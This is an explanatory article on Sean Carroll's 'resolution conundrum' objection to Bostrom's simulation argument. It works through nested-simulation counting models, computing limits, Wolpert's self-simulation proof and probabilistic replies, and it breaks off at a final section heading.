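# Sean Carroll's resolution conundrum: an objection to the simulation argument

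## What is the resolution conundrum, and which argument is it aimed at?

The resolution conundrum is an objection to the claim that we probably live in a computer simulation. The physicist Sean Carroll named it and set it out in *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation*, a 2016 post on his blog, Preposterous Universe. "Resolution" means how much detail a simulated world contains. If simulated civilizations run their own simulations, each with less computing power than the civilization above it, the chain must end in worlds too crude to simulate anybody, and most people may well live in those worlds. But the argument that we probably live in a simulation starts from the assumption that simulating a civilization is easy.

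The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument has a weaker conclusion.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, starts by assuming substrate-independence, the view in philosophy of mind that a mind depends on the right computation and not on any particular material. A mind could therefore run on silicon instead of neurons. He needs only a modest version of this assumption, that a computer would have experiences if it copied the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse.

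Next comes the cost. Bostrom calls a civilization posthuman once it has most of the technology that physical law allows. Such a civilization could turn whole planets into computers, and Bostrom takes 10⁴² operations per second as a rough figure for one computer with the mass of a large planet. For a human brain he allows 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Some 100 billion people have lived, at an assumed 50 years each and 30 million seconds to the year, and from this he gets 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for the entire mental history of humankind. (The multiplication actually comes out about fifteen times higher. Bostrom leaves room for errors of several orders of magnitude, so nothing hangs on the slip.)

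An ancestor-simulation is a simulation of that whole mental history, detailed enough for its people to be conscious. Bostrom estimates that a planetary computer could run one using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. Simulating the environment adds little computation, because the simulators need to include only what the inhabitants would notice. They can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and compress the distant stars, and the computer can generate microscopic detail whenever somebody looks through a microscope.

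The rest is counting. Let f_P be the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive to become posthuman, f_I the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N_I the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilization runs. Then f_sim, the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations, is

```
f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)
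```

The product f_P × f_I × N_I is the average number of simulated histories per original history, and the 1 in the denominator stands for the original. The number of people in each history appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Suppose that one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman, that one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor-simulations, and that each interested one runs a million. The product is then 100, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. For simulated people to make up only half of all people, f_P × f_I would have to fall to one in a million.

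Bostrom thinks N_I would be extremely large, so f_sim can stay well below 1 only if one of the other fractions is tiny. He concludes that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilization at our level ever becomes posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilization is interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with our kind of experiences live in simulations.

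Eight years later, Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki reported a bug in the formula in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011). The cancelling works only if civilizations that run simulations had about as many people in their early history as civilizations that never do. Suppose only two civilizations ever exist. One dies out after 99 million people have lived in it. The other becomes posthuman after 1 million people and simulates its history once. The formula puts a third of all people in simulations, but the true share is 1 in 101. Either of two patches restores the three-part conclusion. One is to assume that these early populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, though even a millionfold difference is acceptable. The other is to count only people who share our place in history, measured, for example, by nearness in time to the first one-megahertz processor.

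Proposition 3 is about a fraction of people, so Bostrom uses a further rule, the bland indifference principle, to reach a belief about ourselves. Under this principle, if a fraction x of all people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and we have no information that makes our own experiences more or less likely than other people's to be simulated, then our credence (degree of belief) that we live in a simulation should be x. He compares this to a stretch of "junk" DNA that x per cent of the population carries without any outward sign. Until you have your DNA sequenced, you should give yourself an x per cent chance of carrying it, however different the carriers' minds are from yours.

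The argument does not say that we live in a simulation. A reader who thinks that civilizations like ours nearly always destroy themselves can accept every step and still believe that our world is not simulated. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that we spread our belief roughly evenly over the three propositions. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but tends not to give a number. When Carroll asked him in a podcast interview, *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, whether we are probably in a simulation right now, Bostrom answered, "I tend to punt on that question." Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites estimates of about 20 per cent from Bostrom's earlier work and about 25 per cent from the philosopher David Chalmers.

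### Carroll's objection

Elon Musk made a bolder claim in June 2016, when he told a technology conference in California that there was a "one-in-billions" chance that humanity does not exist within a computer simulation (The Washington Times, 2016). He based this on forty years of progress in video games, from two rectangles and a dot to photorealistic worlds with millions of players. Carroll credits Musk with reviving public discussion of the idea.

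That August the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi) held a physics conference in Banff, Canada. Its programme, FQXi's *If a Tree Falls* (2016), included a public evening of "speed dating" with scientists at the town library on Friday the 19th. Chalmers had chosen to talk about whether we live in a simulation. One of the younger people at his table objected that simulated civilizations can run simulations too, but with less computing power, so each level must be coarser than the one above it, until nobody can simulate a realistic civilization. Carroll published his post three days later.

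He aims it at "the positive assertion that we probably do" live in a simulation, and he sets out the case for that assertion in seven steps. In other words than his, they run:

1. We have no trouble picturing ourselves creating lots of simulated civilizations.
2. When something is that easy to picture, it probably happens somewhere in the universe.
3. So our universe will probably contain many simulated civilizations over its lifetime, and their people will far outnumber people like us.
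4. We can just as easily picture our own universe as one of many that some higher civilization is simulating.
5. In a collection of universes with many observers, perhaps of some particular type, each should assume that he or she is a typical one.
6. A typical observer probably lives in a simulation at one level or another, and not in the civilization that started it all.
7. So we probably live in a simulation.

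Carroll presents this as a version of the standard argument, but it differs somewhat from Bostrom's. Bostrom leaves open the possibility that civilizations like ours never become posthuman, or that posthumans never care to simulate anybody. Steps 1 to 3 rule out both possibilities based on what we can imagine, whereas Bostrom at least offers estimates of computing power. Step 5, the typicality assumption, also goes further than Bostrom's rule of bland indifference, because it drops his condition that we have no information about which group we belong to.

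Carroll accepts all seven steps for the sake of argument, then adds the point from Chalmers's table. Base reality is the unsimulated world that runs all the others. However much computing power a civilization there has, each civilization it simulates gets only part of it. If every civilization divides its capacity among a thousand simulations, each simulation run from base reality has at most a thousandth of the original capacity. A nested simulation, one run by people inside a simulation, has at most a millionth. At some depth, the worlds have too little computing power to simulate a realistic civilization, and these worlds are the bottom level.

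By the seven steps, civilizations that can run simulations usually run many, so Carroll infers that the vast majority of observers live at the bottom level, though the size of that majority depends on how the worlds multiply from level to level. If we are typical observers, we probably live there too, in a world whose people cannot run simulations of this kind. But the argument began from the premise that simulating a civilization is not hard to imagine. Carroll calls this a contradiction and concludes that one of the premises must be false. It may not be a contradiction, since people might be able to imagine simulating a civilization without being able to do it. Even if the reasoning is sound, it does not show which premise is false. Carroll finds the ease of running simulations "a bit questionable" and the assumption that we are typical observers almost entirely unjustified.

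At the end of the Preposterous Universe post, Carroll says he doubts the argument is original and guesses that people who follow the subject have already debated it.

### What Bostrom had already said

Some of it was in the 2003 paper, where Bostrom notes that simulated civilizations may become posthuman and run ancestor-simulations on computers they build inside their simulated universe. These would be virtual machines, computers that exist only as programs on other computers, and programmers can stack them in any number of layers. He argues that if we ever run ancestor-simulations ourselves, we will have strong evidence against the first two propositions and will have to conclude that we live in a simulation. We would then have to suspect that our simulators live in one as well, and perhaps their simulators too.

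In a parenthesis he adds a reason to doubt that there are many levels. The computing for every level has to be done in base reality, and "simulating even a single posthuman civilization might be prohibitively expensive." He gives no calculation, but his own estimates suggest why. A simulation may have to represent its inhabitants' computers faithfully, down to single logic elements, because people can check what a computer does. For computers like ours, this takes very little computation. But a simulated planetary computer performs 10⁴² operations every second. Unless the simulators find a shortcut, they must carry out at least that many operations themselves for each simulated second, and with the same number they could run between a million and a billion complete human histories.

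If simulating posthumans takes that much computing power, Bostrom writes, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman. He admits that living in a simulation would then no longer be a comforting alternative to extinction, and that our best hope would be that posthumans have no interest in ancestor-simulations.

Peter Jenkins (2006), of Osgoode Hall Law School in Canada, based a forecast on the same worry in *Historical Simulations*. He argued that simulators would want to avoid "stacking", and so would probably end each simulation when the technology to create simulations became widely available within it. He estimated that this point would come in 2050 and called long-range planning beyond it futile, in an abstract that Laboratorium's *Best Abstract I Have Read Today* (2006) reprinted in full.

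Nesting and the computing power it requires had therefore both been discussed before 2016. In Bostrom's and Jenkins's versions, the simulators save computing power by ending simulations early, and until then the inhabitants' world may be as detailed as ours. In Carroll's version, the shortage of computing power makes the simulated worlds coarser. Bostrom takes the computing demands of nesting as a reason to expect few levels and perhaps an early shutdown. Carroll instead combines the limit on the hierarchy with the typicality assumption to argue against the premise that simulations are easy.

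### Which way is down?

Writers on nested simulations use the same words in opposite senses. Carroll puts the unsimulated world at the top and the poorest simulations at the bottom. Bostrom calls the unsimulated world the "basement" and, in the FAQ, the "bottom level of reality". In the 2003 paper, beings at "lower" or "deeper" levels are more powerful because they are closer to the unsimulated world. The astronomer David Kipping's *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) places the base civilization at the top, as Carroll does, and the last generation of simulations at the bottom, but then calls that last generation "base simulations". Harris counts upward from zero for the unsimulated world, so a higher level is more deeply nested. The blogger Scott Alexander, summarising Carroll in Slate Star Codex's *The View From Ground Level*, calls universes that cannot simulate others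 "ground-level" and those that can "high-level".

The confusion goes away if "base reality" always means the unsimulated world, and "bottom level" always means the simulated worlds furthest from it, which lack the power to simulate conscious people. A "leaf world" is one that never simulates conscious people, whether or not it could. Every world at the bottom level is a leaf world, but so is a richly detailed world that its simulators switch off before it runs its first such simulation.

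## Would most simulated people live in worlds that cannot run simulations?

Carroll inferred that most observers live at the bottom level, but he did not calculate their share. It depends on how many simulations each world runs, how many simulated worlds run their own, and how much simulation base reality's computing power can support.

### Counting the worlds

Kipping offers a simple model. Base reality is generation 1, and it runs λ simulations, which make up generation 2. A fraction p of those worlds run λ simulations each, a fraction p of the resulting worlds do the same, and so on down to generation G, where nobody has enough computing power to simulate conscious people. From the second generation on, the number of worlds in generation g is

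```
n_g = p^(g−2) × λ^(g−1)
```

Each generation after the second is therefore pλ times as large as the one before it. When pλ is well above 1, the last generation contains about 1 − 1/(pλ) of all worlds.

Suppose there are three generations of worlds, and every world except those in the last generation runs 1,000 simulations (λ = 1,000 and p = 1). Base reality is one world, the second generation has 1,000, and the third has 1,000,000. That makes 1,001,001 worlds, and 99.9 per cent of them are in the last generation. Adding more generations hardly changes the percentage.

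If pλ is below 1, each generation after the second is smaller than the one before, and the last is nearly empty. The table shows how a ten-generation hierarchy with λ = 1,000 changes as p falls. The figures are averages, so they can include fractions of a world.

| Fraction of simulated worlds that run simulations (p) | pλ | Share of worlds in the last generation | Share of worlds that never run a simulation |
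|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (above the last generation) | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 11% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 99.9% |

The right-hand column does not move. Kipping derives its value, (λ − 1)/λ, for a hierarchy with very many generations, but it holds at any depth, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let T be the total number of worlds and P the number that run simulations. Every simulated world has exactly one parent, the world that runs it, and each parent has λ simulations on average, so there are λP simulated worlds. Base reality is the only world without a parent. Hence

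```
T = λP + 1
P/T = (1 − 1/T) / λ
```

and P/T is always slightly less than 1/λ. Leaf worlds make up the rest, which is at least 1 − 1/λ of the total. The parents need not all run the same number of simulations, as long as λ is their average. The result says little when λ is close to 1. If every world runs exactly one simulation, the hierarchy is a single chain, and only the world at the end of it is a leaf.

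This is a count of worlds, but Carroll's claim is about people. Kipping points out that the two counts agree if people are spread evenly over the worlds. They may not be, because a civilization that survives long enough to run simulations could have a far larger population than one that dies out early. With λ = 1,000, if each world that runs simulations had a thousand times as many people as a leaf world, only about half of all people would live in leaf worlds.

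### Never running simulations and being unable to

Carroll's contradiction arises only if most people live in worlds that *cannot* simulate a civilization. A majority in leaf worlds isn't enough, because a world can be a leaf for other reasons. Its people may die out or have no interest in simulations, or the simulators may switch it off first, as Bostrom and Jenkins suggested. In the bottom row of the table, nearly every world is a leaf, but only one in five hundred is in the generation that lacks the computing power.

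Carroll assumes that civilizations that can run simulations usually do, so p is close to 1 for any world that gets that far. He makes no assumption about how many simulated worlds get that far, so p could still be low overall. But with a thousand simulations per parent, the last generation has 90 per cent of all worlds even if only one simulated world in a hundred runs any. With a million per parent, one in a hundred thousand is enough. Within Kipping's model, then, Carroll's count holds unless simulated civilizations almost never start simulating, which would happen if nearly every simulation were shut down early.

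### How far the computing power stretches

Kipping also assumes that the hierarchy can keep branching at the same rate, with λ and p constant, even though he agrees with Carroll that each generation has less computing power than the last. He suggests that simulations deeper down would be smaller or cruder but might still be good enough to pass for reality. He sees no justification for a more complicated model when we know so little.

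If Bostrom's planetary computer divides its power among a thousand simulations, and each of those does the same, each simulation's share falls to between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations per second after five or six levels. On his estimates, that is the range needed to run ten billion human brains in real time. This very rough figure ignores overhead and the computation needed to simulate the environment, but it suggests that a hierarchy with so many branches would be shallow.

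As Bostrom pointed out, base reality has to do the computing for every level. If its computers can perform B operations in total, and a world with conscious people in it takes at least c operations to simulate, there can be at most B/c simulated worlds, and nesting them does not raise that limit. In the three-generation example, base reality's computers do the work for all 1,001,000 simulations, so its people could have run every one of them directly.

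A fixed computing budget also does not guarantee that the lowest level has the most people. If every world in the example needs the same computing power, apart from the simulations its people run, the second generation itself uses only 0.1 per cent of the budget. The other 99.9 per cent goes to simulations that its people have chosen to run. The simulators in base reality would have to be willing to let them use nearly all of their computing power this way.

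In *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020), the Montreal computer scientists Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard reach the opposite result from Kipping's by accounting for the computing power needed to simulate computers. They first calculate that a computer with the mass of a human brain, using one-billionth of the computing capacity that physics allows, could simulate 1.4 × 10²⁵ brains in real time, which seems to favour huge numbers of simulated people.

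Let D be the computing power that people at a given level devote to simulating minds, averaged over everybody who ever lives there and measured in brains per person. Let e be the efficiency, meaning the number of simulated operations that the simulators get from each physical operation. Let C be the cost of simulating a person's environment, as a multiple of the cost of simulating the person's mind. In this simplified notation, their ratio between the populations of one level and the level above is

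```
N_(i+1) / N_i = D × e / (1 + C)
```

The ratio would be enormous if C were small, but C has to cover the simulated people's environment, which includes their computers. If those people devote as much computing power per person to simulations as their simulators do, then C is at least D, and the ratio must be less than e. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think it unlikely that an advanced civilization could use two or fewer physical operations for each simulated one. If they are right, e is below one half, each level has less than half the population of the level above, and most people live in base reality.

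The two models differ in what decreases as the computing power runs down. Kipping lets the worlds get cruder while their number grows. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard assume that the complexity of simulated people and their physics cannot keep falling, and they hold computing power per person constant, so the population has to shrink. Under their result, most simulated people would not be at Carroll's bottom level, but simulated people would also not be the majority, and the original argument depends on that majority. The result no longer holds if the simulators refuse to supply that much power, or end each simulation before its people build such computers. C could then be small, and simulated people could again vastly outnumber everybody else.

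### Briefer, slower or never-ending simulations

A simulated world can have less computing power without being less detailed. Daniel Kerr, commenting on the Preposterous Universe post, mentioned Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. People can build a working copy of the game out of patterns within it. Each cell of the copy takes up many cells of the original, so the copy is smaller and slower, but it follows the same rules.

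Simulators could also save computing power by running shorter simulations. Paul Torek, another Preposterous Universe reader, argued that levels with less computing power would have briefer simulations, not coarser ones. Civilizations at the lowest level would seem to be on their way to simulating others until someone turned off their simulation.

Simulators can also save computing power by running the simulation more slowly. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard explain that people inside cannot detect a uniform slowdown, because they can compare the speed of one process only with that of another in the same world. Slowing down lets a weaker computer support more people at once, but it does not increase the number of lives the computer can complete over a long period of outside time. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard also expect simulators to prefer fewer people at a higher speed, because a very slow simulation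 is of little use. They add that civilizations might rise and fall in the levels above during a single slow lifetime, and any of them could end the simulation.

In a comment on Carroll's post, Phil Koop questioned whether there must be a bottom level, since a quantity can shrink at every step without ever reaching zero. Computing power might go from 2 units to 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125, and never fall below 1. This is logically correct, but it does not fit a branching hierarchy. If every world runs at least two simulations and each needs at least one unit, the tenth level below base reality needs at least 1,024 units and the twentieth more than a million, so a fixed supply must eventually run out.

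A single chain of simulations does not multiply in this way, but the people at each level still have to be simulated. If every level runs at full speed, each uses at least some minimum amount of computing power, so the chain ends. It can go on forever only if the levels run more and more slowly and base reality has unlimited time.

### What Wolpert proves

*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert 2024) gives the most formal reply to Carroll's premise, and it assumes unlimited time, among other idealizations. Wolpert cites Carroll's post for the claim that each level must be weaker than the one above, and mentions the reply that the decline might level off. He considers that dispute moot because he has proved that a universe can simulate itself.

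Wolpert models a universe as a computer plus its surroundings, which change in discrete steps according to deterministic rules. He assumes that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can calculate how the universe will develop, and that the computer inside the universe can run any program a Turing machine can. The surroundings are finite, but the computer's memory can grow without limit.

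Simulating such a universe from inside seems to require an infinite regress, since the program has to simulate a computer that is running the same program. Wolpert avoids the regress with Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can use its own complete code without receiving it as input. He applies the theorem to the rule by which the universe develops, and concludes that for any time t, some program will eventually stop and output the state of the whole universe at t, including the state of the computer running the program.

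One of his examples helps explain this. The computer records the initial state of its surroundings and then only counts until time t. Its own state at t is easy to describe because it has only been counting. It then calculates the state of its surroundings at t and writes down both states. Wolpert grants that this may look like a mild form of cheating. He shows that a computer can repeat the process over and over, so that it is always simulating a slightly earlier state of its universe.

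Wolpert proves that a computer simulating itself and its surroundings must finish simulating any moment after that moment has passed. If it finished simulating time t by time t, its memory at time t would have to contain a full description of the surroundings and of that same memory, which would be too long to fit.

The proof refutes the claim that a simulated universe must, as a matter of logic, be able to compute less than the universe that runs it. The Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025), a news release about the paper, draws the wider conclusion that simulations "do not have to degrade" and that infinite chains of them are consistent. But Carroll's worry is about how much a civilization can compute with a limited machine. Wolpert's model has no fixed stock of memory to divide up and no deadline, and he expressly sets aside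 whether our physics permits such a computer. He also leaves open how long a self-simulation would take. He briefly considers counting only simulations that run fast enough, in which case universes can again differ in whether they can simulate others in time.

An endless chain would still complicate the counting, because it would have no leaf worlds at the bottom and no total from which to calculate a share. Wolpert adds that a self-simulating universe would contain endless identical instances of us, nested in one another, and that we can't estimate the probability that we are simulated without first deciding how many of them to count.

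### Cheap simulations without nesting

In his podcast interview with Bostrom, Carroll raised a version of the objection that does not involve nesting. Low-resolution simulations are easier to run than high-resolution ones, so he asked whether most observers should find themselves in the lowest resolution possible, "the clunkiest versions of reality". This version does not depend on how deep the hierarchy goes. If a cruder world needs a tenth of the computing power, the same computing power can run ten times as many of them, even if base reality runs them all.

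Bostrom replied that which simulations people run will depend on their purposes as well as on the computing power required. He agreed that, other things being equal, people will run more of the less demanding simulations. But the most common purposes might require more than the minimum resolution, in which case most observers of our kind would live in worlds more detailed than the minimum.

He did not say what those reasons might be, but Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard suggest one. A civilization that wants to learn something useful about itself will simulate societies and environments that resemble its own. Simulations for games or tourism would need much less detail, and probably no quantum physics. They also observe that matter in our world could in principle do vastly more computing than our brains do, which they would not expect if somebody had chosen our physics to save computing power.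 This is some evidence that we do not live in the kind of simulation that needs the least computing power, but we would equally expect it if we did not live in a simulation at all.

Carroll was not persuaded and answered, "Maybe, I don't know." He thought that our own first simulations will have pretty low resolution, and that the question becomes fuzzy once one considers the practicalities. He said this was why he remained agnostic.

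## Does that result contradict the simulation argument?

If Carroll's count is right, most people live in worlds that cannot simulate a civilization. Whether this conflicts with the premise that simulating one is easy depends on who is assumed to run the simulations.

### Somebody can, but perhaps we can't

The simulation argument requires that *somebody* can simulate civilizations, while Carroll concludes that *we* probably can't. These claims are compatible, and Carroll's even depends on the other, because a bottom level exists only if somebody at a higher level runs it. Similarly, the sterility of nearly all mules isn't evidence that animals can't breed, since every mule has parents.

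The Preposterous Universe post doesn't separate the two claims. Step 1 is about what "we" can imagine creating, step 2 is about what happens "at least somewhere in the universe", and step 3 is that our own universe will probably contain many simulated civilizations. Step 3 conflicts with the conclusion that we probably live at the bottom level, because a bottom-level universe will never contain a simulated civilization, and two incompatible claims cannot both be more likely than not. So Carroll has found an inconsistency in the seven-step argument as he wrote it. The inconsistency disappears if step 3 is only that civilizations in base reality run many simulations, but then we need some reason to believe this about base reality, which we may never have observed.

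In the FAQ, Bostrom accepts something close to Carroll's conclusion while answering the objection that nested simulations would need exponentially more computing power. He says simulators could avoid this by preventing simulated civilizations from using too much computing power, or by ending those civilizations (though not necessarily the individuals in them) shortly after they begin to. Unless base reality allows infinite computation, most civilizations might then be "leaf nodes of the simulation tree", simulated themselves but never running genuine simulations of their own. Bostrom sees no contradiction in this possibility. His leaf worlds need not be crude like Carroll's, since their simulators may have intervened, but their people never simulate anybody either.

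### Counting each civilization once

Bostrom's propositions can be true together. As he told Carroll in the podcast interview, "more than one of them could be true." So even if most civilizations never run simulations and one of the first two propositions is true, the third could also be true.

Suppose base reality contains one civilization, which runs a million simulations and ends each one before its people become posthuman. Only one of the 1,000,001 civilizations becomes posthuman, so proposition 1 is true if we count the simulated ones. The other million are simulated, so proposition 3 is also true. If the simulators instead let every simulated civilization become posthuman, and all of those civilizations lost interest in ancestor-simulations, propositions 2 and 3 would both be true.

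The overlap is unavoidable. If parents run an average of a million simulations each, fewer than one world in a million runs any, by the earlier count of leaf worlds. This fraction equals f_P × f_I, so at least one of f_P and f_I must be below one in a thousand.

This causes trouble for the 2003 formula, because Bostrom defines f_P over "all human-level technological civilizations". Suppose "all" includes the simulated ones. In the example, f_P is 1 in 1,000,001, f_I is 1 and N_I is a million, so their product is just under 1 and the formula puts just under half of all people in simulations. The true share is 99.9999 per cent. The same thing happens in every finite hierarchy. With T worlds in total, of which T − 1 are simulated and all have equal populations,

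```
f_P × f_I × N_I = (T − 1) / T
f_sim           = (T − 1) / (2T − 1)
```

and the second fraction is always below one half, however many simulations there are. If f_P covers simulated civilizations too, the formula counts them twice, once as simulations and once as originals.

So the first factor has to count only unsimulated civilizations. In the example, f_P is then 1, and the formula gives the right answer. Bostrom and Kulczycki count this way in the appendix to their patch, where they add up the "real beings" first and the simulated beings separately. Propositions 1 and 2 then describe unsimulated civilizations, and even if a large majority of simulated worlds can't run simulations, that is no evidence for either proposition.

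This reading also limits what we can infer from the propositions about our own future. Bostrom infers from proposition 1 that humankind will almost certainly die out, or at least never become posthuman. That follows only if we belong to the group that f_P describes. If we are simulated, our prospects depend on what happens to simulated civilizations. Bostrom concludes his paper by saying that unless we live in a simulation, our descendants will almost certainly never run an ancestor-simulation. If Carroll's count is right, they probably won't run one even if we do live in a simulation.

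### Can simulated people trust their evidence?

The objection has a stronger reading. Bostrom bases his claim that simulations are feasible on the physics of computation as we observe it in our world. If we live at the bottom level, our physics may be a simplified version of the real physics, or an invention. The argument's conclusion would then remove our reason for accepting its premise that simulations are feasible.

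In the FAQ, Bostrom answers a general form of this worry by considering two cases. If we are in a simulation, then base reality evidently permits simulations, and proposition 3 is true. If we are not in a simulation, we can trust our evidence about computing, and the original argument shows that at least one of the three propositions is probably true. The three-part conclusion therefore holds in both cases.

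In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (2012), the philosopher Jonathan Birch had already pointed out a gap in a version of this reply. If proposition 3 says that almost everybody is simulated, our being simulated does not make it true. For all we would know, our simulators need a galaxy-sized computer to simulate one person. Nor could we learn much from powerful computers in our own world, because simulators could fake them by simulating a single observer's experiences. Simulated people could be sure only that at least one civilization can run at least one simulation. Bostrom's two cases therefore establish a four-part conclusion: we live in a simulation, or one of the three propositions is true. His three-part version still holds if proposition 3 just means that we live in a simulation, which is closer to the FAQ's wording than to the 2003 paper's.

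Someone might reject propositions 1 and 2 because humanity seems to be doing well. We are building better computers every year, we show no sign of dying out, and plenty of us would love to run ancestor-simulations. Bostrom's two cases are not enough for this optimist to conclude that we probably live in a simulation. All these observations are about our own world, and if our world is simulated, they are only weak evidence about whether civilizations in base reality become posthuman.

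Birch illustrates the difficulty by changing Bostrom's junk-DNA example. You are told that 60 per cent of people carry a certain sequence, but you also know that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. Birch sees no reason why your credence that you are a carrier should then be at least 60 per cent. You can trust the figure only if you have grounds to think you aren't a carrier, and in that case you should base your credence on those grounds instead.

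Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, offers the optimist a way out. Thomas agrees that evidence from inside a simulation can't directly show that simulated people are in the majority. But we can ask what our evidence supports *on the assumption that we are not simulated*, since on that assumption it does describe base reality. In Thomas's example, there is then a 90 per cent chance that no simulated people like us exist, and a 10 per cent chance that there are 100 of them for every unsimulated person. The three possibilities have these relative weights:

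| Possibility | Weight |
|---|---|
| No simulated people exist, and I am unsimulated | 9 |
| Simulated people outnumber the others 100 to 1, and I am unsimulated | 1 |
| Simulated people outnumber the others 100 to 1, and I am simulated | 100 |

The first two weights come from the 90 and 10 per cent, and the third from the hundredfold majority. The odds that I am simulated are 100 to 10, or 10 to 1. Thomas proves that, in general, the odds of being simulated are at least as high as the average number of simulated people per unsimulated person that we should expect if we are unsimulated.

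This version avoids Carroll's conclusion. The optimist now claims only that our descendants might well run simulations *if* we are unsimulated. The optimist can therefore stop expecting them to run simulations after concluding that we are probably simulated.

Thomas's argument does need our other evidence to be roughly neutral, and it may not be. Our universe is more than ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators would find it easier to simulate a small inhabited region and fake the appearance of the rest. So we have evidence that we are not simulated if we know that the universe really is vast, but not if we know only that it *looks* vast. Thomas tentatively defends the view that in this situation we may not know that it is vast, but admits to having no compelling argument for that view.

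### Kipping's reply, and his odds

Kipping answers Carroll more directly, arguing that people at the bottom level can't create conscious beings but may still be able to build very detailed simulations that contain none. They would see their simulations improving, suppose that simulating conscious beings was possible, and arrive at Bostrom's three propositions just as we did. Kipping says this "somewhat" dissolves the contradiction. Alexander's reply in Slate Star Codex is similar, except that his bottom-level people can have all the computing power they like and still fail to produce consciousness.

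The reply does explain how people at the bottom level could come to believe that simulating a civilization is easy, but it also makes that belief less useful as evidence. If they would find the idea just as natural as people who can run such simulations do, we can't infer which group we belong to from the fact that we find it natural.

Kipping then calculates the probability that we live in a simulation. He compares two hypotheses, that nobody ever simulates conscious people and that somebody does. Let q be the probability that somebody does, and N the number of simulated worlds there will be in that case. Then

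```
P(we live in a simulation) = q × N / (N + 1)
```

Kipping sets q at one half because he sees no prior reason to favour either hypothesis. With 1,000 simulated worlds, the answer is 49.95 per cent, and more simulations bring it closer to 50 per cent without ever reaching it. He concludes that we are slightly more likely to live in base reality. He gets nearly the same result when he adds the information that we have not run any simulations. (He treats this as if it meant that we never will, although a civilization in base reality also has a time before its first simulation.)

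The result depends almost entirely on q. If q is 0.9, the result is about 90 per cent, and if q is 0.1, it is about 10 per cent. Kipping suggests that even odds may be too high for the simulation hypothesis, because it is the more complex of the two hypotheses. Dividing belief evenly also gives different answers depending on how we list the options. Kipping merges Bostrom's first two propositions into one hypothesis and gets a half, whereas Bostrom spread his belief over three propositions and got roughly a third.

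Anybody who accepts Kipping's even odds must also think that an unsimulated humanity would almost certainly never run simulations on a large scale. Suppose N is a million, and we learn that we live in base reality. By Kipping's method, the probability that anybody ever simulates conscious people then drops from one half to 1 in 1,000,002, because a random inhabitant of a hierarchy with that many simulations would almost certainly be simulated. Thomas instead starts with the probability that an unsimulated humanity would run such simulations. If that probability is at least 10 per cent, and they would produce a million simulated people for every unsimulated one, the odds that we are simulated are at least 100,000 to 1.

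Both calculations follow the same rules of probability, but they use our knowledge of computers and human wishes to set different quantities. Thomas has the better case, because that knowledge describes base reality only if we live in it.

### What would it show if we ran one ourselves?

Bostrom and Kipping agree that if we ever run simulations with conscious people in them, we should conclude that we almost certainly live in one. In Kipping's model, our success would rule out the hypothesis that nobody ever runs such simulations. With λ simulations per parent, the chance that we are in base reality would be λ/N, which is tiny if the hierarchy has many levels.

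Harris is not so sure. Simulated people can fail to run a simulation because the computers that run their world aren't powerful enough, but this can't happen in base reality. If we succeed in running one, that is therefore some evidence that we are in base reality. It is also evidence against our living in a simulation that prevents further simulations, and for our living in one that allows them. Harris calls the evidence "equivocal" overall, but suspects that simulators would usually have reason to prevent simulations within simulations, in which case our success would count against our being simulated.

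Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on how many simulated worlds run simulations of their own. In each row of this table, base reality runs 1,000 simulations, and so does every simulated world that runs any.

| Hierarchy | Worlds that run simulations | How many of those are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| One layer: no simulated world runs any | 1 | 0 |
| Two layers: one simulated world in 1,000 gets to run some | 2 | 1 |
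| Two layers: every world in the first layer runs some | 1,001 | 1,000 |

If only one layer is possible, whoever runs a simulation is in base reality. With two full layers, their chance of being in base reality is 1 in 1,001, and Kipping's formula gives the same figure. Bostrom's remarks about leaf nodes fit the first two rows better than the third. If simulators reliably stop simulated civilizations from simulating others, then running an ancestor-simulation would show that we are *not* simulated, contrary to what he wrote in 2003.

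Thomas makes a related point and credits part of it to the philosopher P. J. Lewis. Since most simulated worlds contain no simulations, a simulated person would be unlikely to discover a secret laboratory full of them, so discovering one could be evidence that the discoverer is not simulated.

If we succeeded in running simulations, that would rule out the hypothesis that nobody runs them, which makes it more likely that we are simulated. It would also put us in the small group of worlds that run simulations, which always includes base reality, and this makes it less likely. In the hierarchy with two full layers, simulated worlds outnumber base reality by about a million to one, but among worlds that run simulations the ratio is only 1,000 to 1. Our success would therefore make someone who began with Kipping's even odds much more confident of being simulated, but would make someone who was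 already certain that this hierarchy exists less confident. Both would end at 1,000 to 1.

In practice we don't know how many layers there are. Suppose we give a probability of one half to there being no simulations, a quarter to the single layer and a quarter to the two full layers. Our chance of being simulated is then about 50 per cent. If we now run a simulation, we rule out the first possibility, but the other two remain about equally likely because about one world in a thousand runs simulations in either case. With a single layer we must be in base reality, and with two we are almost certainly simulated, so our chance of being simulated is still about 50 per cent.

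### Would anybody dare?

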